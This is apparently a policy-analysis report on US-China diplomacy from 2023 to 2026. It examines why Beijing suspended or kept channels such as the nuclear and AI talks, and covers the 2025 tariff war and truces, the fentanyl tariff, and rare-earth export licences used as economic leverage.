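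State Department spokesman Matthew Miller called the decision "unfortunate". He said China had chosen "to follow Russia's lead" in refusing to discuss arms control while there were other problems in the relationship, according to *China says halted nuclear arms talks with US*. Russia had rejected arms control talks with Washington although the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range weapons was due to expire in February 2026. Miller argued that China's approach undermined strategic stability and made an arms race more likely. Kerry had similarly argued on climate that some dangers are too serious to wait for better relations.

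### Was Taiwan the reason?

The dates count against Beijing's explanation. China had refused another meeting by 1 May, and its embassy gave a different reason at the time. Washington had not yet approved the two June sales, which made up nearly two-thirds of the total value. In August 2023, the Biden administration had also offered Taiwan military financing for the first time, under a programme that normally serves sovereign states, yet Sun still came to Washington that November.

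Beijing also had its own reasons to avoid the subject. The Pentagon estimated that China had more than 500 operational warheads in May 2023 and would probably have more than 1,000 by 2030. The United States had about 3,700, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. A country with the smaller but faster-growing arsenal gains little from talks about transparency, because disclosure would help its rival plan against it and an early limit could leave it permanently behind. China preferred to discuss a promise by nuclear powers not to use the weapons first, which it says is already its policy. American officials were open to this. Arms Control Today's *Biden Arms Policy Stays Course Despite Buildup* quoted Vaddi saying Washington would not "shy away" from the proposal, and Stewart had made similar comments in May.

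Beijing kept military contacts open in 2024, which is the best evidence that Taiwan was not its only reason for suspending the arms control talks. It had cut those contacts over Taiwan in 2010 and 2022, but six weeks after Lin's announcement it agreed to the first video call between theatre commanders. If arms sales had spoiled the atmosphere for arms control talks, they should have spoiled it for military talks too.

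Taiwan may still have been more than an excuse, since a government that wants to protest will naturally suspend talks it can do without. Most plausibly, there was no second meeting because Beijing had little interest in one, and the arms sales explain why it announced this in July and in those terms. If so, the halt was a poor way to put pressure on Washington, which could not expect to get the talks back by cancelling a sale because China had been refusing them anyway. But the announcement did shift the blame, because Beijing, which in May would not discuss its arsenal, could now present itself as a government whose interests Washington had ignored. It also made it harder for Beijing to return quietly, because it would have to explain which conditions had changed.

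### Geneva, 14 May 2024

The AI talks took six months to arrange after Woodside. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) agrees with the Chinese account on who attended. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, translated the Chinese account. CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) gives an official English version of Beijing's positions.

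| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Led by | Tarun Chhabra, technology director at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology | Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania |
| Also present | Commerce Department | Ministries for science and for industry, the state planning agency, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office |
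| Main complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | American "restrictions and repression" in AI |
| On global rules | Build consensus on AI that is "safe, secure, and trustworthy" | Make the United Nations the main channel |

Washington did not publicly explain what misuse it meant. China's complaint covered American limits on the sale of advanced AI chips, which Washington did not intend to lift through talks. American officials had also ruled out technical collaboration, according to the newsletter article *U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement*. That left an exchange of views as the only likely result. Both governments called the talks constructive. According to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024), nobody had expected concrete decisions or a joint statement, and the meeting produced neither.

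### Why no second round followed

Washington sent technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks of AI, while Beijing sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The divide is less clear in the attendance lists, since China's delegation included its science and industry ministries and the two leading Americans worked on technology as a matter of national security. But the choice of Yang fits Carnegie's account, because his department manages relations with the United States and has no particular expertise in AI. Washington could have offered to ease chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments, but it rejected that idea in 2024, and the Carnegie Endowment thinks it was right to. Without such a trade, China had little prospect of gaining anything by repeating its complaint at a second round.

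Neither side said in May whether or when they would meet again, but Geopolitechs called a second round likely because both governments had spoken well of the first. In late August, Sullivan met Wang Yi in Beijing. They agreed to hold the second round "at an appropriate time", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024). The White House account of the same meeting mentioned only "next steps" on AI safety and risk.

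The Chinese account listed the theatre commanders' video call beside the second round of AI talks. The White House said the call would happen soon, and it took place within two weeks, which shows how much a near date matters. Both militaries understood the call's purpose, and each had a commander whose job was to make it. Nobody had the same responsibility for the AI talks. Center was only acting in his post, Chhabra worked for a White House with less than five months left, and Yang was responsible for the whole relationship with the United States.

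The American election then made it easy to delay a second round. Officials preparing for it in the autumn could not promise that the next president would want the results. When reporters asked Sullivan in November whether he had assurances that Trump would carry out what Biden and Xi had agreed on AI, he answered "No, obviously not", according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, had warned a week after the Geneva meeting that a Trump administration might suspend the AI talks. No further meeting was scheduled when Trump took office.

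No public evidence shows that either government refused a date. The written reference to a second round came from Beijing, though "an appropriate time" can also be a polite way to postpone one. American officials had complained openly when China declined to discuss nuclear weapons, but neither the August account nor the White House's account of the presidents' November meeting contains a similar complaint about AI. That makes a flat Chinese refusal less likely but does not rule one out, because Washington may have kept quiet to protect the one AI agreement it still hoped to get.

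### The Lima statement

That agreement came on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese wording was almost the same. The two governments also promised to be prudent in developing military AI. This promise appears in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024) but not in its main account of the meeting, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024).

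Sullivan said the two countries had never made such a statement together. He saw no imminent risk that anyone would hand nuclear weapons to AI, but he worried about the longer-term risk of two nuclear powers with advanced AI being unable to agree on anything in either field. The statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons and has no means of verification. It does not cover AI in early-warning systems or in the advice that reaches a leader, where a machine's error could shape a decision that a human formally makes.

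The Lima commitment also did not require Beijing to discuss the size of its arsenal, the subject it most wanted to avoid. Four months after suspending the nuclear talks over Taiwan, China agreed to a nuclear commitment with a US president who had just restated his Taiwan policy. Neither government's account of Lima mentioned resuming the arms control consultations. The Taiwan dispute evidently did not prevent all agreement on nuclear weapons, provided the agreement required little of either side and the presidents could announce it themselves.

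Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) called the Lima statement the most significant advance from otherwise modest AI discussions. The Geneva meeting probably contributed, since Table.Media's *AI dialogue* (2024) reported the day before it that Washington was urging China to join a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons. But Beijing apparently changed its position late. A reporter pointed out to Sullivan that China had declined to sign a similar text from a conference in Seoul about two months before Lima. Sullivan would not explain the change and said that further steps were up to China. The presidents named no officials to work on them.

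### Would Beijing withhold AI talks?

Because China announced that it was suspending the arms control talks, Miller could dispute Lin's reasoning, and anyone could watch for a change in the conditions Lin had set, though they were vague. When talks lapse without an announcement, there is no one to blame and no demand to meet. In principle that makes a lapse easier to reverse, because neither side has to back down, but someone still has to want another meeting enough to propose a date and a subject. New channels are the most vulnerable to lapsing. Annual military talks can follow the format of the previous round, and officers expect another. After Geneva, the AI talks had no customary date or shared draft.

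The nuclear talks had nearly lapsed by the time Lin spoke. China had left the American proposals unanswered for months, and the two sides had no date for another round. His announcement gave a reason for a gap that already existed. A count of declared suspensions therefore misses talks that lapse without an announcement, and it can overstate how often the declared reason caused talks to stop.

The events of 2024 offer limited but somewhat encouraging evidence about AI talks. In July, Beijing suspended arms control talks with Washington over Taiwan but did not suspend the AI channel. In August, it agreed to another round of AI talks at the same meetings where Wang told Washington to stop arming Taiwan. This suggests that Beijing did not regard AI talks as a favour to Washington, since it had an obvious opportunity to withdraw them.

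That restraint has at least two other possible explanations. AI talks gave Beijing an official setting to attack American chip controls, so it may have kept them for its own purposes. They were also worth little to Washington, which had not publicly pressed for a second round, so stopping them would have put no pressure on it. The AI Dialogue agreed in September 2026 includes an incident channel that Washington might badly need, so Beijing's conduct over a single exploratory meeting is weak evidence of how it would treat that channel.

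## The 2025 tariff escalation and the truces from Geneva to Busan

By mid-April 2025, the United States had added 145 percentage points to its tariffs on most Chinese goods since February, and China had added 125 points to its tariffs on American goods. The two governments agreed a truce in Geneva in May and have extended it three times, most recently to 10 January 2027. The conflict was far larger than the 2018–19 one, and this time Washington openly tied a tariff to a non-trade issue, the supply of fentanyl. Even so, neither government seems to have declared any non-trade channel suspended because of the tariffs.

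### From 10 percent to 145

On 1 February 2025, Trump signed the first order, which imposed a 10 percent tariff on all Chinese goods over fentanyl. A month later, the White House's *Executive Order 14228* (2025) doubled the rate to 20 percent. On 2 April Trump announced a separate 34 percent tariff, citing the trade deficit. China matched it, and both countries kept raising their general tariffs until each reached 125 percent. The 20 percent fentanyl tariff brought the US total to 145 percent, as the law firm Fredrikson explained.

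| When | New US tariffs on Chinese goods | China's general counter-tariff | Average US rate, including older tariffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 February 2025 | 10% (fentanyl) | None, but 10–15% on selected goods | – |
| March 2025 | 20% (fentanyl) | None, but tariffs on selected goods | 39% |
| Early April 2025 | 54% (20% + 34%) | 34% | 73% |
| Mid-April 2025 | 145% (20% + 125%) | 125% | 164% |
| 14 May 2025, after Geneva | 30% (20% + 10%) | 10% | 49% |
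| November 2025, after Busan | 20% (10% + 10%) | 10% | 39% |

The averages come from the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Tariff Actions Since 2018* (2026), which does not adjust them for exemptions. Importers paid much less. According to USAFacts' *What is the average US tariff rate?*, customs duties were 10.9 percent of the value of Chinese imports in 2024 and 30.6 percent in 2025. *Tariffs Incidence* found that lags, exemptions and gaps in enforcement had kept the rates actually paid on all US imports at about half the legal rates. The peak also lasted only about five weeks. An average of duties paid leaves out goods that nobody imported because the tariff was too high.

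China had fewer imports to tax than the United States did, because it sells the United States more than four times as much as it buys. It therefore cancelled orders, opened antitrust cases, restricted some American firms and put export controls on rare earths.

### The truces of 2025

The Geneva terms divided the 125 percent tariffs into three parts. Each side cancelled the 91 points added after the first April round, suspended 24 points for 90 days and kept 10, according to China Daily's *China, US announce measures to ease tariff tensions* and the White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Geneva* (2025). Washington also kept its 20 percent fentanyl tariff. The suspended 24 points would return if the two sides let the 90 days run out, so each side kept a threat against the other without making a new one.

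China also promised to take "all necessary administrative measures" to suspend or remove the non-tariff measures it had taken since 2 April. This promise is harder to verify than a tariff, which anyone can check in a customs notice.

The statement named Vice Premier He Lifeng as China's representative for further talks, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer as the US representatives. They could meet in either country or in a third one, and every round in 2025 took place in a third country.

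The two sides met in London on 9 and 10 June and in Stockholm on 28 and 29 July. The White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Stockholm* (2025) extended the Geneva terms for another 90 days from 12 August and mentions London only as a meeting. In Stockholm, China again agreed to "adopt or maintain" the steps on non-tariff measures, which suggests that they were unfinished eleven weeks after Geneva.

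The second period was due to end on 10 November. Negotiators met in Madrid and Kuala Lumpur before then, but the truce was most obviously strained in October, when Beijing widened its rare-earth controls. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of that month and agreed to a longer pause. Washington halved the fentanyl tariff to 10 percent. Both sides kept the 24 points suspended for a year and halted the port fees they had begun charging on each other's shipping. China agreed to buy more American soybeans. It also suspended export controls for a year, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*.

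Truces set to expire every few months made business planning difficult, but they also gave officials a reason to meet, which the AI talks of 2024 had lacked.

### A new legal basis in 2026

Trump had imposed both the general and the fentanyl tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, but on 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the act did not authorize them. The government had collected about $166 billion under that law on imports from all countries, according to the Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Effective Tariff Rates and Revenues (Updated July 13, 2026)* (2026), and it began paying large refunds in May.

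Trump replaced these tariffs with a 10 percent tariff on imports from around the world, under a section of the Trade Act of 1974 that limits such tariffs to 150 days. When that tariff expired in July, the administration turned to Section 301 of the same act, which allows tariffs in response to unfair trade practices. It imposed a 12.5 percent tariff on Chinese goods because China does not ban imports made with forced labour. Xu (2026) reported in *China condemns US over new Section 301 tariffs* that Beijing condemned the tariff but did not retaliate. By August the tariff rate importers paid on Chinese goods was 22.8 percent, 17 percentage points lower than a year earlier.

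The ruling made the truce lopsided because China could still restore its 24 suspended percentage points with an announcement, while Washington had lost its 24 along with the tariff they were part of. China also kept its 10 percent retaliatory tariff after Washington had lifted the tariff that prompted it. When Beijing renewed its suspension on 9 November 2026, its tariff commission said it had noted Washington's stated plan to rebuild the lost tariffs under Section 301, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of 24 pct additional tariff on U.S. goods* (2026).

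Meanwhile, the two governments were working on more permanent arrangements than the truces. At their Beijing summit in May, Trump and Xi agreed to create the Board of Trade, which is to identify tariffs both countries could lift, and a parallel board for investment. In Washington in September, they extended the truce by two months, to 10 January 2027, and agreed on a framework for $30 billion in reciprocal tariff cuts. The Board of Trade's farm working group first met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, according to Anews. The tariff cuts had not yet taken effect.

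### The tariffs of November 2026

The day after the farm talks ended, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) proposed new tariffs on China and 13 other economies. They follow an investigation into excess manufacturing capacity that began on 11 March (USTR 2026). The increase is smaller than the headlines suggested.

- China's proposed rate is 20 percent, on top of tariffs of up to 25 percent that date from Trump's first term.
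- It would replace the 12.5 percent forced-labour tariff, so most affected goods would pay about 7.5 points more.
- USTR wrote that the rate should be closer to 40 percent without the current negotiations.
- The proposal exempts energy, critical minerals, fertilisers, some chips and medicines, and the goods covered by the $30 billion framework.

News India Times' *Trump proposes new tariffs on China, Europe, India and other trade partners* (2026) reported that the truce caps the tariffs at 20 percent. This equals the combined rate of the two tariffs in force after Busan, 10 percent for fentanyl and 10 percent on Chinese goods generally. Washington was therefore proposing to restore the November 2025 level on a firmer legal basis, though a challenge to the forced-labour tariffs is already before the US Court of International Trade.

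None of this is final. Written comments close on 5 January and hearings start on 25 January, according to *Washington’s excess-capacity dragnet*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. The truce expires between those two dates, so Washington will know whether the truce has survived before it has to choose between a 20 percent tariff and a higher one.

Greer said China understood there would be some level of tariffs and that these fell within that understanding. China's commerce ministry, in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. additional tariffs on China, other economies* (2026), reserved the right to take "necessary measures". It also noted the exemption for the $30 billion of goods and asked Washington to speed up the cuts. In the same week, Beijing extended until 27 January its suspension of a ban on exporting several critical minerals to the United States, and a Chinese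 airline agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets. Dan Wang of the consultancy Eurasia Group said the tariffs had not surprised China. "It has become a pattern before every major top leader summit," she said in The Standard's *China warns of 'necessary measures' after new US tariffs* (2026). Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in December.

The calm ended on 30 November. Beijing put export controls on certain advanced robots that day, and hours later three US departments warned companies about the risks of doing business in China, according to The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*.

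### Washington's linkage: tariffs for fentanyl

The fentanyl tariff is the clearest case of issue linkage by Washington in this history, because the order itself sets out the terms. The White House's *Imposing Duties To Address the Synthetic Opioid Supply Chain* (2025) provides that the tariff will be removed once the president determines that Beijing has done enough, through "cooperative actions", to relieve the opioid crisis. If Beijing retaliated, he could raise it. The order gives no number of arrests, seizures or deaths that would count as enough, so Trump alone decided whether Beijing had met the condition.

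In Buenos Aires in 2018, Xi promised controls on fentanyl as part of a package that delayed a tariff increase. In 2025 the United States imposed tariffs first and required China to act on fentanyl before it would remove them.

The two governments also disagreed about whether China was obliged to police the trade in precursor chemicals. The American order says that China has the police and surveillance powers to stop the trade but "simply is unwilling" to use them, and it accuses the Communist Party of subsidising the exporters. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs replied that fentanyl was an American problem and that China had helped out of goodwill, for example by controlling fentanyl-type substances as a class in 2019 at Washington's request. China's police ministry added that the United States had reported no seizures of Chinese fentanyl precursors since those controls began, according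 to Fortune (2025). That claim covers only what Washington had reported to Beijing, so it does not show that traffickers had stopped shipping precursors.

Beijing's warnings about drug cooperation grew stronger over the next five months, but it never announced a halt. In February, the foreign ministry said tariffs were bound to harm cooperation. In March, China published a white paper on its fentanyl controls and said it was ready for practical cooperation but opposed pressure, China Daily reported. On 13 May, the day after the Geneva statement, spokesman Lin Jian said the tariff had dealt "a heavy blow" to dialogue and cooperation on drugs, according to Free Press Journal's *China Condemns US Fentanyl-Linked Tariffs, Says Crisis Is America's Problem, Not Beijing’s*. He made much the same complaint in July, according to CGTN's *U.S. 'fentanyl tariffs' undermine China-U.S. anti-drug cooperation*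 (2025).

In August 2022 China's foreign ministry included drug cooperation among the work it suspended over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, which had nothing to do with drugs. When Washington imposed a tariff on China over fentanyl in 2025, Beijing protested but suspended no cooperation. The most likely reason is that the order made removal of the tariff conditional on cooperation. Suspending drug work would have confirmed Washington's accusation and given up something Beijing could offer later. Beijing did use drug cooperation as a bargaining tool, at least in part, since Washington lowered the fentanyl tariff as part of the Busan deal.

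Whether linking the tariff to drug cooperation worked depends on how much that cooperation contributed to Trump's decision to halve the tariff in November 2025. He halved it nine months after imposing it, which suggests that his promise to remove it had some credibility. But the cut was part of a larger bargain that also covered rare earths, soybeans and shipping.

Beijing also had reason to doubt that cooperation on drugs would ever remove the rest of the fentanyl tariff. Trump wanted tariffs for other purposes, including a smaller trade deficit and more factories at home. His threat was easy to believe because he lost little by carrying it out, but the same motives made his promise to lift the tariff harder to believe. *Tariffs Incidence* found that the tariffs passed almost entirely into import prices, so American importers bore most of the cost. The administration's conduct after the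 Supreme Court's ruling supports Beijing's doubts. It set out to rebuild the same 20 percent on grounds of excess capacity, and none of the tariffs that the Congressional Research Service listed as current in August 2026 rested on fentanyl.

When Xi offered Trump deeper cooperation on drugs in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump no longer had a fentanyl tariff to lift in return, although Xi still had other American tariffs and restrictions to consider.

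### What happened to the other channels

Beijing had cancelled the military safety talks over Pelosi's visit, but this time officers kept meeting twice a year under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, even as tariffs passed 100 percent. During the truce, in the spring of 2026, Beijing reportedly held back a visit by a senior Pentagon official, but because of an arms package for Taiwan rather than tariffs.

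The United States and China do not appear to have held their AI talks in 2025, but the tariffs can hardly be the reason, because those talks had lapsed before Trump returned to office. Beijing had also put the nuclear talks on hold by then.

Trump and Xi met more often after Busan, three times in 2026. The Straits Times lists the tariff framework, the extension of the truce and better communication on AI risks among the results of their earlier meetings that year. The two governments thus added AI risks to their official talks during the trade conflict.

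One explanation for this record is that both governments needed the channels that survived. This fits the maritime meetings well, because a collision between warships would have been more dangerous in April 2025 than in a calm month, and neither navy gains if a tariff dispute also puts its crews at risk. It fits drug cooperation less well, because Washington wanted that cooperation much more than Beijing, which valued it as a bargaining chip.

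The other explanation, that there was little left to suspend, is only partly right. It accounts for the arms control and AI talks, which were idle by January 2025, and for the four cabinet-level dialogues of Trump's first term, which had ended long before. But six of the eight channels that Beijing closed in August 2022 had reopened by the end of 2024. Even if the climate talks meant little once Biden's officials had left, Beijing could have cancelled the maritime meetings, the defence policy talks or the calls between theatre commanders, or stopped accepting deportation flights. It had done all of this before, but did not do so in response to the tariffs.

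Need is therefore the better of the two explanations, but the way Beijing chose to retaliate probably mattered as much. In 2018 it had responded in kind, answering tariffs with tariffs and military sanctions by cancelling military exchanges. In 2025 it again kept its retaliation to trade, where it could do real damage by restricting rare earths without giving up anything it wanted elsewhere. A country without that leverage might have been more tempted to cancel talks.

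The tariffs of November 2026 are a further test of whether Beijing suspends cooperation over trade, because it now has more to suspend than in early 2025, including the AI Dialogue. Its reported responses so far concern trade and technology, and the commerce ministry did not threaten any other channel in its reply to the 20 percent proposal. But the test is mild, because the proposed rate stays within the limit that Beijing had accepted and nobody will pay it before the hearings in late January.

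## Rare-earth licences and probes of US chip firms as retaliation

In 2025 Beijing retaliated against American tariffs partly by restricting exports of rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets, jet engines and chipmaking. China controls 91 percent of rare-earth refining and 94 percent of magnet production, according to Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026). Chinese regulators have also opened cases against American chip companies. These measures can cost American firms money within weeks, while a cancelled meeting may not hurt Washington for years, so a government that can use them should have less reason to stop talks on drugs, military safety or AI. The record of trade disputes is consistent with this, but there is little sign of it in disputes over Taiwan.

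### How a licence delays a factory

On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced his worldwide tariffs, China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) began requiring export licences for seven medium and heavy rare earths. MOFCOM's *Announcement No.18 of 2025* (2025) lists samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. It covers the metals, their alloys, oxides and compounds, and some magnets that contain samarium, terbium or dysprosium. The rules do not single out any country, so they affect Japanese and European buyers as well as American ones.

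The Chinese exporter, not the foreign buyer, applies for the export licence. *Navigating China’s export control license application*, by Canada's Trade Commissioner Service, sets out the paperwork and deadlines.

1. The exporter sends MOFCOM the contract, a technical description of the goods and a certificate stating who will use them and for what.
2. MOFCOM has up to 45 working days to process the application. If it consults other bodies on national security, there is no time limit, and the State Council, China's cabinet, decides any case that raises concerns.
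3. The exporter declares the goods to customs as controlled items. If customs officers doubt the declaration, they hold the shipment until they have an answer.

The simplest licence lasts a year and covers one export to one user, so the next delivery needs a new application. A general licence covers repeated exports, typically over three years. MOFCOM often misses its own deadlines, according to the service's *Understanding China's Export Control Law*.

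Suppose a German factory keeps six weeks' stock of motor magnets containing dysprosium and cannot buy them outside China. Its supplier applies for a licence on the day the rules take effect. If MOFCOM takes the full 45 working days, or nine weeks, to decide, the factory stands idle for at least three weeks. If the licence takes six months, the factory stands idle for about twenty weeks. Because MOFCOM has not refused the licence, the owner has no decision to contest. MOFCOM also learns from the applications which foreign companies depend on which metals.

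Some American companies have waited more than six months for mineral licences, according to Reuters' *China rare earth firms halt some US shipments over geopolitical worries* (2026). Exports of many rare earths and magnets had recovered since the spring of 2025, but shipments to the United States of yttrium, which protects the blades of jet engines and gas turbines, were still about half their 2024 level. China sent the United States no yttrium for two months and then 27 tons in July 2026. In November yttrium cost about $1.15 million a ton in Europe and $9,144 in China, a gap that barely existed before the controls, according to Kern's *Yttrium’s 125-Fold Price Gap Looms Over Trump-Xi Talks In Shenzhen* (2026).

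Japan has fared worse. China exported no terbium to Japan between January and August 2026, compared with 20 tons in the same months of 2025, and yttrium shipments fell by 98 percent. Reuters does not report Beijing's reason for the cuts, but they show that China can keep supplies to a large industrial economy very low for most of a year.

### Rules for goods made abroad

On 9 October 2025 MOFCOM added five more rare earths to the list and put controls on rare-earth processing equipment, lithium-battery materials and superhard materials, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. Under the notice translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), a company outside China would need a Chinese permit to export certain items made abroad, even if they never passed through China, when listed Chinese rare earths accounted for at least 0.1 percent of their value. A $1,000 magnet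 containing $1 of such material would need a permit. The notice also covered listed items made abroad with Chinese mining, refining or magnet-making technology.

The United States uses similar rules to control foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. On 29 September Washington extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. Ten days later MOFCOM copied this 50 percent test when it said that, in principle, it would refuse permits to foreign military users and to blacklisted companies and their subsidiaries.

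At talks in Kuala Lumpur on 25 and 26 October, the two governments agreed that each would suspend its measure for a year, according to Project Blue (2025), a minerals consultancy. They announced the exchange after Trump and Xi met in Busan. The provisions on foreign-made goods were due to start on 1 December, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), so they never took effect. The International Energy Agency estimated in July 2026 that the expanded controls, if China applied them in full, could put about $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk, as Kern reported. That figure is the value of output that relies on the materials, not a forecast of losses.

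### Probes, bans and blacklists

Chinese regulators can also put pressure on American companies through their sales in China. In recent years they have barred operators of key infrastructure from buying products from the American memory-chip maker Micron. They have opened antitrust cases against Nvidia, which designs the leading AI chips, and Qualcomm, which makes chips for phones. They have also opened an anti-dumping case that could lead to import duties on American analog chips, which process signals such as sound and voltage.

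An investigation hurts a company before it reaches a finding, because customers and investors do not know how it will end. Regulators can drop it without changing any law, so it is convenient to trade away in a truce. They can also describe it as ordinary enforcement, so outsiders have to infer from the timing whether it is retaliation. Xi reportedly offered in Buenos Aires in 2018 to approve Qualcomm's purchase of NXP, an early precedent for using a regulator's decision as a concession. Beijing opened antitrust cases as tariffs rose in 2025.

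Cases against chip companies can hurt Chinese firms in a way that mineral licences do not. Driving Nvidia out of China would also hurt Chinese AI developers, who want its chips enough to rent them in data centres abroad. Chinese manufacturers can more easily replace analog chips, which do not need the most advanced production methods.

The motive was clearer in August 2026, when Beijing sanctioned the Responsible Business Alliance, an American group that monitors supply chains, and several US auditing firms. Beijing said it was responding to restrictions by the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) on Chinese testing laboratories, drones, routers and other equipment. The sanctions also led a handful of Chinese suppliers to stop shipping rare earths to American customers, one source told Reuters, because they feared punishment for following an audit programme connected with the alliance.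 Other firms had stopped earlier, some because a buyer might resell the material to a banned user. The suppliers stopped without an order from Beijing, so Beijing may not be able to restart shipments quickly.

### What is still in force

| Chinese measure | American step before it | Position at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024: ban on exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, and stricter checks on graphite | Tighter limits on chip technology | Suspended until 27 January 2027, but ordinary licensing still applies |
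| April 2025: licences for seven rare earths | Worldwide tariffs | In force and never suspended |
| October 2025: more rare earths, battery materials and foreign-made goods | Export limits on subsidiaries of blacklisted firms | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

MOFCOM first suspended the October rules until 10 November 2026, then extended the suspension by two months the day before it expired. The rules will take effect on 11 January unless Beijing extends the suspension again, according to Global Trade Alert's *China*, a database of trade measures. The American rule on subsidiaries is also suspended until January, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia fallout puts trade truce to the test as Xi welcomes Trump* (2026).

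Kern called the November extension a "cheap gift" because the truce had not suspended the April licences, which were hurting buyers. But the October rules would have affected far more goods, so suspending them was still worth something to Washington. US officials say China is not supplying rare earths as it agreed to in Busan, and Chinese officials reply that the FCC's restrictions broke the same agreement.

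### Why a licence might take the place of a halt

Beijing can adjust rare-earth licences more finely than it can adjust a dialogue. It can delay licences for one metal or one customer, then approve a batch of applications before a summit. Reva Goujon of the research firm Rhodium Group told Reuters that she expected such approvals before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, and that the controls had been "very effective" in restraining the US agency that writes export restrictions. When Beijing suspends a dialogue, it usually has to explain why in public.

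Beijing has also gained more from licences than from suspending cooperation. Within a month of publishing the October rules, it had obtained a one-year pause in an American regulation. Its eight countermeasures of August 2022 brought no comparable change in American policy on Taiwan. This comparison is biased towards licences, because Washington can pause a regulation but could not undo Pelosi's visit. It also leaves out what the two sides traded besides the two rules.

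Beijing has a reason to protect trade talks because it needs them to bargain with rare-earth licences. Greer asked He Lifeng for "concrete actions" on rare earths in a video call in autumn 2026. In October MOFCOM offered to keep easing licences for Europe and asked Europe to help with licences for Chinese companies in return, according to Global Times' *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses* (2026). It wanted to do this through an existing dialogue on export controls. Beijing could still cancel talks on drugs or AI without losing any bargaining power over minerals.

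Beijing could have used its minerals to retaliate in November 2026, after Washington limited Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. MOFCOM threatened countermeasures and asked for consultations in the same statement. Eight days after the American announcement, it extended the pause on the gallium ban. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* pointed out that letting the pause expire would have been retaliation without any new restriction. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, said China was showing "some patience" and still had many options.

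Zhao Minghao, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai who does not speak for the government, said that China was separating the chip dispute from the truce while keeping a "re-escalation switch" in case Washington's next chip measure went further. In 2021, Chinese officials had refused to separate climate cooperation from other disputes, but in this case separation protected a truce that Beijing wanted.

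Another reason for the restraint, according to Hindustan Times, is that Xi wants calm relations before a Communist Party congress in 2027. But in 2022 an approaching congress gave Chinese leaders a reason to look tough, so the political calendar alone cannot explain why Beijing held back this time.

### The test of 2022

Beijing did not have its present system of mineral controls when Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022. Global Trade Alert's inventory of Chinese controls on critical raw materials begins in 2023, and the ban aimed at the United States dates from December 2024. If Beijing suspended talks in 2022 only because it lacked a better way to retaliate, it should be less likely to suspend them now. But MOFCOM's April 2025 rules took effect the day it issued them, so Beijing could probably have restricted some minerals in 2022 if it had wanted to.

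The cases in this history differ both in the subject of the dispute and in whether Beijing already had the mineral controls.

| | Before December 2024 | Since December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Dispute over trade or technology | 2018–19: tariffs in return for tariffs, and a cancelled trade visit | 2025: rare-earth controls, with no dialogue declared suspended; November 2026: a threat of countermeasures |
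| Dispute over Taiwan | 1995, 2010, 2022 and 2024: Beijing halted visits or talks | May 2026: Beijing reportedly held back a Pentagon visit |

Whether Beijing suspends cooperation depends more on the subject of the dispute than on the tools it has available. It did not suspend unrelated dialogues over tariffs in 2018, years before it had rare-earth licensing, so the licences cannot be the main reason for its restraint in 2025. They may still have mattered, because the 2025 tariffs were several times higher and Beijing needed a stronger response than in 2018.

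The May 2026 report describes the only Taiwan case with the mineral controls in place, and it counts against the argument because Beijing reportedly still withheld a meeting. The evidence is thin, since neither government confirmed the visit. In July 2024, too, Beijing both sanctioned American arms companies and halted the nuclear talks.

### When Beijing might use both

Whether Beijing slows licences instead of suspending talks, or does both, depends partly on how much pressure it wants to apply. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Washington loses 4 points and Beijing 2 if drug talks stop for a year, while Washington loses 6 and Beijing 1 if licences are slowed for three months. To impose a loss of 5, Beijing only needs to slow licences, which also hurts it less than stopping the talks. To impose a loss of 9, it needs both measures, and Washington then loses 10 and Beijing 3. Slower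 licences therefore replace suspension in a moderate dispute and accompany it in a severe one. Chinese leaders treat Taiwan as the most serious subject in the relationship, so a crisis there is the most likely occasion for both.

Beijing has also suspended talks for reasons other than the loss this causes the other side. In 2022 its officials described respect for their position on Taiwan as the foundation of all cooperation. On that view, continuing talks after a serious provocation would suggest that nothing important had happened, even if MOFCOM delayed many licences. The Chinese public can also see a halt in talks more easily than a delayed licence.

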